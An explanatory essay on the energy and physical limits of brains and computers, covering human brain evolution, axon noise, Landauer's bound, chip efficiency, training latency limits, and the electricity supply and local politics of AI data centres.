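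Holly Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) offered a different explanation for the timing of birth, which they called the energetics of gestation and growth hypothesis. A fetus needs more energy every week, but a mother can use only so much energy day after day. In their account, labour begins when she approaches that limit, at roughly twice her resting rate, because she could not support much more growth through the placenta.

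Experiments on walking undermined one premise of Washburn's argument, that a wide pelvis makes walking inefficient. If it did, women should use more energy than men to walk the same distance. Anna Warrener and colleagues found no such difference, as *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* recounts. This suggests that the pelvis could widen somewhat without making walking much less efficient. The finding doesn't cover every possible disadvantage of a wide pelvis, though, and *Squatting, pelvic morphology* proposes repeating the experiment with women in late pregnancy.

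Mothers reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025). This is a problem for the energy account, in which pregnancy ends because the mother has reached her energy limit. A mother who can use more energy after birth was probably not at her absolute limit before it. Defenders of the account could answer that a placenta may be unable to deliver as much energy as milk can, but then the limit is the placenta's capacity, not the mother's total energy supply.

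The fossil evidence is also inconclusive. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* simulated fetal heads of different sizes passing through reconstructed australopithecine pelvises. A head with the proportions of a newborn ape's was on average too big, which suggests that babies were already being born with relatively undeveloped brains. *Cooperative Breeding* places the human pattern of brain growth millions of years after the start of upright walking, and concludes that the pelvis could not have started that pattern. The simulations rely on only three fossil pelvises and on assumptions about soft tissue, so I would not treat their results as conclusive.

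In both accounts, the limit applies to the size of a newborn's brain, not an adult's. Humans avoid it by growing about 70% of the brain after birth. This moves most of the energy demand from pregnancy, when only the mother can supply it, to the years when other people can help feed both mother and child.

### A larger energy budget

All the energy savings described so far assume that total energy use stayed the same. Cosmos' *Chubby waistline blame your big brain* reports that Herman Pontzer, who helped measure the energy chimpanzees use to walk, doubted that a smaller gut and more efficient walking saved enough energy to offset the brain's needs. In 2016 Pontzer and colleagues measured total energy use directly.

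They measured energy use with a method called doubly labelled water. The subject drinks water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the rates at which they leave shows how much carbon dioxide the body has produced, and so how much energy it has used.

The team studied 141 humans and 56 great apes. Adjusted for body size, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans, according to The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains*. Even the smallest of these differences exceeds the 336 kilocalories that the extra neurons need. But the surplus also supports other things, such as more frequent births, so not all of it is available to the brain.

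This seems to contradict the starting point of the expensive-tissue hypothesis, that humans have an ordinary resting metabolism. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison, because humans use an ordinary amount of energy for a mammal but a lot for a great ape. Body fat also hides part of the difference between humans and other apes, because it uses little energy and humans have more of it. Isler and van Schaik compared humans and chimpanzees at equal fat-free mass and got 1,230 to 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest for a human and 1,080 to 1,250 for a chimpanzee. The older chimpanzee data behind that comparison came mostly from infants, so the exact gap is uncertain.

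Aiello has since changed her view of how to estimate total energy use. In *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* (2025), she describes the old method, which added the energy used in activity to the resting rate, as essentially wrong. New measurements suggest that each species keeps its total within a fairly narrow range. If so, calculations like the one for walking above are only rough guides, because a body that uses more energy on one activity may use less on another, leaving the total unchanged.

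### Slow childhoods and shared food

The brain's energy demands are greatest in childhood. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. Its use was equivalent to 52.5% of the body's resting energy needs in boys and 59.8% in girls at birth, and rose to about 66% by the age of four. Older estimates had put the peak at birth, at up to 87%.

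Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most glucose. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that humans evolved to delay body growth to free up energy for the brain. The timing fits well, but it isn't enough to show that one causes the other. Slow growth might also be useful because a small child needs less food during the years it spends learning.

Mammals with large brains take longer to raise each offspring or have fewer at a time, and their longer lives do not fully make up for this. Isler and van Schaik argue that every lineage therefore has a "gray ceiling", a brain size beyond which the population breeds too slowly to recover from a disaster. They estimate it at about 600 to 700 cubic centimetres for apes, roughly half the size of a modern human brain. Ape mothers, who raise their young without help, can have only one every five to eight years, according to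 Innovations Report's *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain*.

Help from others can raise this ceiling. Among carnivores and rodents, species whose young receive more care from animals other than the mother tend to have larger brains. Among nonhuman primates, however, species with helpers have more young but smaller brains. Isler and van Schaik suggest that this is because helpers mostly carry infants rather than feed them, and because much of a primate's brain growth happens in the womb, where helpers can do little. Human helpers, by contrast, bring food, and human brains grow mostly after birth.

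The sharing may have begun with hunting, because a group that kills a large animal has more meat than the hunters can eat at once. *Cooperative Breeding* also places shared childcare early, as a likely trigger of brain growth. Neither meat-sharing nor shared childcare leaves clear fossil evidence, so the order of events remains uncertain.

Isler and van Schaik tested how well several such factors together predict brain size in primates, after correcting for body size. Lifespan and a diet that stays stable through the year explained about half the variation. Adding the size of newborns raised this to 79%, and adding care from others and group size raised it to 82.5%. When they included humans, the figure rose to 86%, so humans seem to be an extreme case of the general primate pattern. These are correlations, and a large brain could itself cause a long life or a stable diet.

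### Electric fish

The energy demands of large brains have been tested in mormyrids, African fish that find prey and communicate with weak electric pulses. In one species, the elephantnose fish, the brain makes up 3% of body mass, compared with 2 to 2.5% in humans. *Why big brains are rare*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how Kimberley Sukhum, Bruce Carlson and colleagues compared 30 mormyrid species with brains of very different sizes. The species with the largest brains used the most oxygen, and those with the smallest used the least.

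The researchers found little evidence that large-brained species had evolved smaller organs elsewhere. An earlier study had found an unusually small stomach and intestine in the elephantnose fish, so one species may make a trade-off that the family as a whole does not. Carlson suggests that animals can support a moderately larger brain by using less energy elsewhere, but that an extremely large one requires more energy in total. This would help explain why studies of different animals disagree, and it fits Pontzer's measurements of humans.

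The fish also show how a large energy budget can restrict where an animal lives. Species with large brains tolerate low oxygen poorly, which may confine them to big, fast-flowing rivers. Their smaller-brained relatives can also live in swamps.

### Where brain growth stopped

Human brains have not grown for tens of thousands of years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Neanderthals averaged 1,415. Present-day humans average about 1,350, but researchers disagree about whether the difference reflects a real decline.

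In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) assembled 987 skulls spanning almost ten million years and used a statistical method to find when the trend in brain size changed. They found that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggest that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by the group, so each person needed less brain, and they compare this with ants that divide labour within a colony.

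Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the data and found no decline 3,000 years ago or at any other time since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Over half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 came from the period in which the decline supposedly began, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV). Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where farming and complex societies developed at different times. DeSilva's team has since defended its conclusion, placing the decline between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago. The date in particular looks uncertain because so few skulls come from the crucial period.

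Even a real decline would save little energy. A 10% fall in brain volume, from 1,500 to 1,350 millilitres, would save roughly 35 to 50 kilocalories a day if energy use fell in proportion.

The lack of growth is harder to interpret. Farming gave some populations more food without giving them larger brains, but energy may still have been the binding constraint. Many early farmers ate poorly, and evolution has had little time to respond. Farming is only about 10,000 years old, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, use 11,500 years as an illustrative time for a single new mutation to spread through a population. In their model, large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs mature, and brain size levels off when that selection no longer increases it. If the model is right, human brains could have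 stopped growing without running short of energy or room in the pelvis.

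## Limits set by signal delay, noise and heat

More food lets an animal run more neurons, but it doesn't shorten the distance signals travel between them or stop the random motion of molecules from setting off false signals. Computers face similar problems with distance and heat. Some of these problems set hard limits, while others only make each further improvement require more resources than the last.

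### Delay and wiring in large brains

Axons, the output fibres of neurons, have to be longer in a larger brain, so signals take longer to cross it. An elephant's brain is about five million times the size of a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*.

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. By that rule, speed grows with the square root of width. If a brain doubled in diameter, its signals would have to travel twice as fast to keep the delay the same, so its axons would have to be four times as wide. Each axon would then have twice the length and 16 times the cross-section, so it would take up 32 times the volume, while the brain's volume would grow only eightfold.

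Brains compromise between short signal delays and compact wiring. Larger species have somewhat thicker axons than smaller ones, but their signal delays are still longer, and white matter, which consists mostly of axons, takes up a larger share of their brains. Large brains also save wiring by grouping neurons that do similar work into modules, with many connections within each module and few between modules. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this is why large brains have so many specialised areas, and that these areas are not in themselves a sign of intelligence.

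Having fewer long connections may make a brain work less well. In 2009 Edward Bullmore and colleagues studied 29 healthy people and found that those whose brain areas communicated most directly had the best working memory. The sample was small and the finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that a brain can't keep growing by cutting its long connections.

Primates avoid some of these problems because most of their neurons stay small as their brains grow. Scientific American reports that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the same number as a human brain, would weigh 45 kg.

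### Noise in thin fibres

Even smaller neurons would shorten the distances further, but they would be less reliable. The channels that let ions through a neuron's membrane are proteins so small that heat alone can flip them open. Simon Laughlin, who helped draw up the 2001 energy budget for grey matter, compares a channel to a gate on a spring. Heat keeps opening the gate if the spring is loose, but stiffening the spring increases the energy needed to open the gate.

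Neurons' channels are sensitive enough to open by accident, but neurons have many of them, so the accidental openings mostly average out. With n channels, the random variation is roughly 1/√n of the total signal, so an axon with a quarter as many channels is about twice as noisy.

Laughlin and his colleagues calculated in 2005 and 2007 how thin an axon can get. At a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres, one ion channel opening at random can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

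This is close to a hard limit on the width of an axon, but not on what a brain can do. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that Laughlin doubts brain function has an absolute limit comparable to the speed of light, and that he expects diminishing returns instead.

### Landauer's bound

The best-known physical limit on computers concerns heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information always releases at least a certain amount of heat. For example, a computer erases information when it resets to 0 a memory cell that was equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1.

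1. Before the reset the cell has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. After the reset it has only one possible state, and its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q must be at least kT ln 2.

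At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

A memory cell also needs an energy barrier between the 0 and the 1 to keep its bit. The chance that heat carries the cell over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At a barrier height of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, which makes the cell useless. Making the barrier n times as high lowers the chance to 1 in 2ⁿ.

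Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If each transistor had one chance of error per tick, energy barriers of 50 times Landauer's bound would allow about 130,000 errors a second, and doubling the barriers would reduce that to less than one error a century.

Conventional chips turn all the energy stored in a switch into heat each time it discharges. In principle, a reversible computer could recover most of that energy and avoid erasing bits. Few researchers work on the idea, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that statistical physicists generally regard it as a non-starter.

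### How much better transistors can get

Current chips use far more energy than reliable computation requires, and much of that energy goes into moving data. The table uses approximate figures for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors, collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
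|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

To estimate how far CMOS could improve, Ho and colleagues added the lowest plausible energy for switching transistors to the lowest plausible energy for charging wires:

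Energy per operation = Q × n + c × l × n × V²

Here n is the number of transistors that switch, and each one charges one wire. Q is the energy per switch, c is the wire's capacitance per metre, l is its length and V is the voltage. Voltage affects the wires' energy use most because it is squared, so lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that energy use 49-fold.

None of these quantities has a known minimum, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation, and drew random values from the ranges many times. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much work, so the limit at that precision is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so efficiency could still improve about 207-fold. The uncertainty is roughly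 a factor of five either way, which gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

By October 2024 the most efficient chip was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That left room for about a 140-fold improvement. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which includes research up to September 2026, still puts the rate of improvement at roughly 40% a year. Three years at that rate would have reduced the original 207-fold room for improvement to about 75-fold, and using up the rest would take another 13 years.

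Chip makers advertise much faster progress. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that its Blackwell chips produce up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation when running DeepSeek-R1, and that its newer Vera Rubin system produces up to 10 times as much as Blackwell. Multiplied together, these gains would exceed the total improvement that Ho and colleagues thought possible.

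The two measures differ, though, because NVIDIA counts the work done in serving a model, which also improves with less precise arithmetic, better memory and faster links between chips. NVIDIA's figures are also best cases, and the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Rubin's lead over Blackwell is smaller in some comparisons than in others.

The limit applies only to digital chips that work broadly as today's do, not to reversible computing, optical wiring or designs that combine memory with processing. Even for CMOS chips, it is an engineering estimate that could change with better knowledge of materials or circuits.

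### The latency wall

Energy limits training, and so does the need to do its steps in order. A model has to finish learning from one batch of text before it starts the next, and within each batch the data passes through the model's layers one after another. Adding chips can speed up each step, but the steps still have to happen in order.

The shortest possible training time is therefore:

Time = (training tokens / tokens per batch) × number of layers × delay per layer

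In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated the delay from measurements on Nvidia hardware. Starting a matrix multiplication and sharing the result among eight closely linked chips takes about 13.7 microseconds. A typical layer needs four such multiplications in a row, and in training the data passes through it twice, forwards and backwards. That makes about 110 microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI rounded up to 120.

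Epoch AI calculated that the largest model a developer could train in nine months, using 20 tokens per parameter and batches of 60 million tokens, would have 700 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 230 million batches and about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Each batch could take only a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers. In a very large cluster, where signals pass between many groups of chips, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds and the limit falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

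Larger batches help by reducing the number of training steps. Training adjusts the model's parameters once per batch, and averaging over more text makes each adjustment more accurate. Past a critical batch size, extra text improves the adjustment very little, so doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps.

Epoch AI put the latency wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, after allowing for some growth in batch size and for other uncertainties. It expected power and chips to limit training first, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

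Training becomes less efficient well before it reaches its absolute limit. When developers spread a calculation over more chips, each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it must exchange. If a chip's part of a matrix multiplication halves in all three dimensions, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that waiting for data would leave chips idle for much of a three-month run larger than about 10²⁸ FLOP. The best existing connections between servers could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP, with an absolute limit near 10³¹.

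Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2027. That date now looks too early, at least for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models used less than a hundredth of that compute. Developers could also raise the limit by linking more chips directly or by building models with fewer, wider layers. Nobody knows how far they can change a model's shape or enlarge its batches before the model learns less well.

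Distance between data centres may limit training less than these delays suggest. Copies of a model at different sites can work on separate parts of a batch and combine their results once per batch, instead of once per layer. In October 2025 Epoch AI described how a single training run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

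If evolution left brains far short of what physics allows, computers could keep improving long after they matched us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, said in 2021 that the brain was roughly half a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell (2022) argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. If Cannell is right, AI hardware would have little room left to improve by the time it matched the brain, which would make a sudden leap far beyond human ability less likely.

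The brain uses far more energy per operation than Landauer's bound. Cannell estimates that it has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds. If the brain uses 17 watts, each synaptic operation takes about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 60 million times the bound. The physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes close to the bound, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020).

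Cannell's claim depends on a much higher minimum. He treats a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies two numbers by letting many charged particles through, and estimates that eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them. On this estimate, all the brain's synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. For the wiring, he divides each fibre into sections about a nanometre long and assumes that a signal uses about one electronvolt (56 times Landauer's bound) in each section. This adds roughly another watt, compared with the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

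He also argues that heat keeps the brain from being much smaller. A brain a tenth as wide that used the same power would have a hundredth of the surface area for losing heat. Chip makers face the same problem and keep processors thin and flat to make cooling possible.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) objects that these minimums don't follow from thermodynamics. Storing a bit reliably takes a high energy barrier, but a device can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue either, and a digital device could multiply two eight-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional,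 irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

Real chip wires use about as much energy as Cannell's model predicts, which he took as support for the model. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, attributes that energy use to voltage instead. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because energy rises with the square of voltage, their wires use roughly half a million times the energy that signalling requires. Byrnes knows of several ways to close the gap in principle but doubts that any will reach commercial chips soon.

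A debate with cash prizes, partly funded by Cannell, produced a counterexample to Cannell's wire model. One entrant calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, far below the model's minimum of 10. The organiser, Gietelink Oldenziel, had been sympathetic to Cannell but concluded in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that the wire model was probably invalid.

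So thermodynamics doesn't put the brain near a limit. Cannell's narrower claim about ordinary hardware holds up somewhat better. He estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their physical limit, which overlaps with the range Ho and colleagues reached by a different method. But he expected their efficiency to improve less than tenfold in practice, which is below that range.

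### Using more energy instead

Even if Cannell were right about the brain's efficiency, AI companies wouldn't have to match it. Some early readers of his essay compared brains to birds, which fly very efficiently but much more slowly than aeroplanes. Brains evolved in animals that were often short of food, whereas a company can buy as much electricity as it can afford and connect to its data centres.

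Electricity has so far been a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, H100s running at full speed would use about $2 million of electricity to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, counting only the chips. If chips become much cheaper, electricity will make up more of the cost, and the efficiency limit will then restrict how cheap computing can get.

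Cannell estimated that an AI agent with human-level ability would need about a kilowatt, costing around $2,000 a year with cooling. A reader replied that this was very little for such a system, and Cannell agreed that energy probably wouldn't be the main constraint on the first such agents. He still expected the world's power supply to limit their number. At a kilowatt each, a billion agents would need 1,000 gigawatts, not far below the 1,200 gigawatts that Epoch AI gives for total US generating capacity.

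## Electricity supply for AI

AI companies can make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity, but only if they can get it to the chips. The US nominally has plenty of generating capacity. According to Epoch AI, its power plants averaged 477 gigawatts in 2023, about 40% of their maximum output. Delivering a gigawatt to one place within a year or two is harder, and local voters increasingly object.

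### The power draw of one data centre

A data centre's power draw is the number of chips, times the watts per chip, times an allowance for everything else on the site:

Power = chips × watts per chip × computing overhead × building overhead

Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes in the watts per chip the chip's share of its server's power, including ordinary processors and memory. It gives a typical overhead factor of 1.14 for other computing equipment. The typical factor for building overhead, mainly cooling, is about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

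OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings with 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A good figure for the watts per chip comes from a SpaceX company filing about Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes it as saying that the first 110,000 Blackwell chips there draw about 210 megawatts, or 1,900 watts each. For Abilene, that gives:

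- Servers: 400,000 × 1,900 watts = 760 megawatts
- All computing equipment: 760 × 1.14 = 866 megawatts
- Whole site: 866 × 1.4 = 1,213 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the computing equipment at 824 megawatts, based on company statements, so the formula comes within about 5%.

A human brain uses 17 to 25 watts, so at its peak the site uses as much power as 48 to 70 million brains. Each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, accounts for about 3,000 watts of that peak, as much as 120 to 180 brains. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

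### Forecasts and what companies have built

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how much power the largest training run of 2030 would need. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including overheads, for a total of 27 megawatts. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use about 5,000 times as many operations as Llama 3.1 405B did.

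Power would grow much less than that. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long, which spreads the same work over more days. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

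Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A company that combined many sites might get about 8 gigawatts, with a plausible range of 2 to 45. The range was wide because it was unclear how fast data centres would expand and how much of the new capacity would go to AI.

A year later Epoch AI worked with EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, on a new forecast. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses this relationship:

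Growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in length of run)

Training compute had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. The forecasters assumed that efficiency would improve by 33 to 52% a year and that training runs would lengthen by 10 to 20% a year. At the midpoints of those ranges, power demand grows by 4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. With uncertainty in all three rates included, the range is 2.2- to 2.9-fold. The largest run would go from drawing about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

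The middle of that range is faster than the historical 2.2-fold a year, mainly because the forecasters expected training runs to lengthen more slowly. A run that lasts more than about 15 months will produce a worse model than one that starts later, with better chips and methods, and finishes at the same time. But a company that can't train for longer might settle for less compute instead of building a bigger cluster, and then power use would grow more slowly. The forecasters did not work out in detail whether anyone could supply so much electricity.

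Construction has so far kept pace with the forecast. In late November 2026 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 1,246 megawatts for computing equipment alone, already enough for the run predicted for 2028. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest under construction or planned among those it tracks, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A 16-gigawatt run, the top of the 2030 range, would need several sites of that size.

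At the forecast rates, the largest training run should have drawn roughly 330 to 490 megawatts by August 2026. The largest known run was still just over 100 megawatts that month, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's database. Developers disclose little about their training, so there may have been bigger runs. But the companies also had reasons to wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how they put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long and costly run.

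Large sites also do many jobs at once. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share Colossus 2. Epoch AI, summarising the 2025 forecast, said that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference.

Total demand, by contrast, seems to have grown faster than the forecasters expected. They used 10 gigawatts as the worldwide total for AI in 2025 and thought it could pass 100 by 2030. Epoch AI has since estimated that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. Part of the difference is that the newer figure counts every chip sold, whether or not it is in use. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 two years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

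A 4-gigawatt training run by 2030 therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025. Power per run was just over 100 megawatts in August 2026 and would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to reach 4 gigawatts by mid-2030. The pressure on the grid doesn't depend on a run of that size, though, because data centers use electricity whatever their chips are working on.

### Chips in months, power in years

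At Abilene, the first building was running 16 months after builders began clearing the land, and all eight were running after about 29 months. Power plants take longer. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US power projects that started operating in 2025 took a median of five years from their first request for a grid connection. Data centre developers typically ask to receive power within two years.

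Several delays add up before a large new customer or power plant can connect to the grid. The utility has to study how the connection will affect the rest of the grid, and it may then need new power lines and transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies says US utilities are also out of practice because demand barely grew for about 25 years. New gas plants need turbines, and the wait for a large turbine is about three years, with makers effectively sold out into 2029 or 2030, according to the online publication The Power Bill. This source is unsigned, so its dates are less certain than the others.

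The insurance broker Howden found that power to data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2% (reported in Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

Data centres are growing much faster than the grid, but from a small base. They used about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth takes up only about 1% of grid capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. But if both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's growth by about 2030. That would leave nothing for electric cars, electric heating and new factories, which Gramlich says account for about half of the growth in demand. AI is also growing much faster than data centres as a whole have grown. In the 2025 forecast with EPRI, AI's power capacity rises by 60 to 70% a year.

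Howden calculates that to keep their share of the grid at 5% through 2030, data centres would need up to 58% of their power, about 110 gigawatts, to come from outside the grid. It considers this unlikely. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, expects 50 to 60% of data centre projects to take longer than the one to two years developers hope for.

Little of the missing power will come from new plants this decade. In the high-demand scenario of Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), obstacles to construction mean that existing gas and coal plants meet most of the extra demand until 2030 by running more. They can do this because utilities build enough plants for the hottest afternoons and coldest nights, and many stand idle the rest of the time. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026)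 likewise argues that the US has enough electricity for its data centres and that the problem is getting it to them.

### Local votes and household bills

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and voted against the data centres in 40. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the details for Ohio, which had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other communities banned all data centres. Four more, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned those that use over 25 megawatts, about a sixth of what one building at Abilene needs.

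Such votes may overstate the opposition elsewhere, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. But in a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, and in an October poll 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building them. Developers can go to another town or state, so each local ban mostly delays them. Moving will be harder if bans spread to places with good grid connections.

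Electricity costs were among voters' main concerns, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Arshad reports on a *Nature Energy* study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that in 2025 data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50% of a household's bill, so a 20% rise would add 6 to 10% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on.

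Feng and You also found that data centre growth led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs across four US grids in 2025. Data centres paid $3.12 billion of this, or 38%, which left other customers with about $5.1 billion. The burden was heaviest for poorer and rural households.

Other evidence is more favourable to data centres. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower retail prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often rose less than the national average.

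Both findings can be true. While a grid has spare capacity, a big new customer helps to pay for existing lines and plants, which can lower everyone's rates. Once that capacity is used up, a new customer of that size forces the utility to build more lines and plants. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices in early 2026 were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

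### Ways around the grid

The quickest way to avoid the wait for a grid connection is to generate power on site, usually from natural gas. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. Its Colossus 2 data centre has no utility power, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put them there to get faster approval. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will also have their own gas plants. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, June 2026) predicts that by 2028 more than half of the data centres built each year will rely on on-site power.

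On-site power usually costs more than grid power, and it can harm people nearby. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed turbines for its first data centre there. The wait for large turbines also limits how much power developers can generate this way, although they can use smaller ones. xAI's first Memphis site has 12 turbines of about 16.5 megawatts each. Generating a gigawatt would take about 60 turbines of that size.

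Some states, including Delaware as of August 2026, require data center developers to supply their own power. Such rules can protect households from paying for new power plants. They don't make power arrive sooner, since developers who no longer wait for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead.

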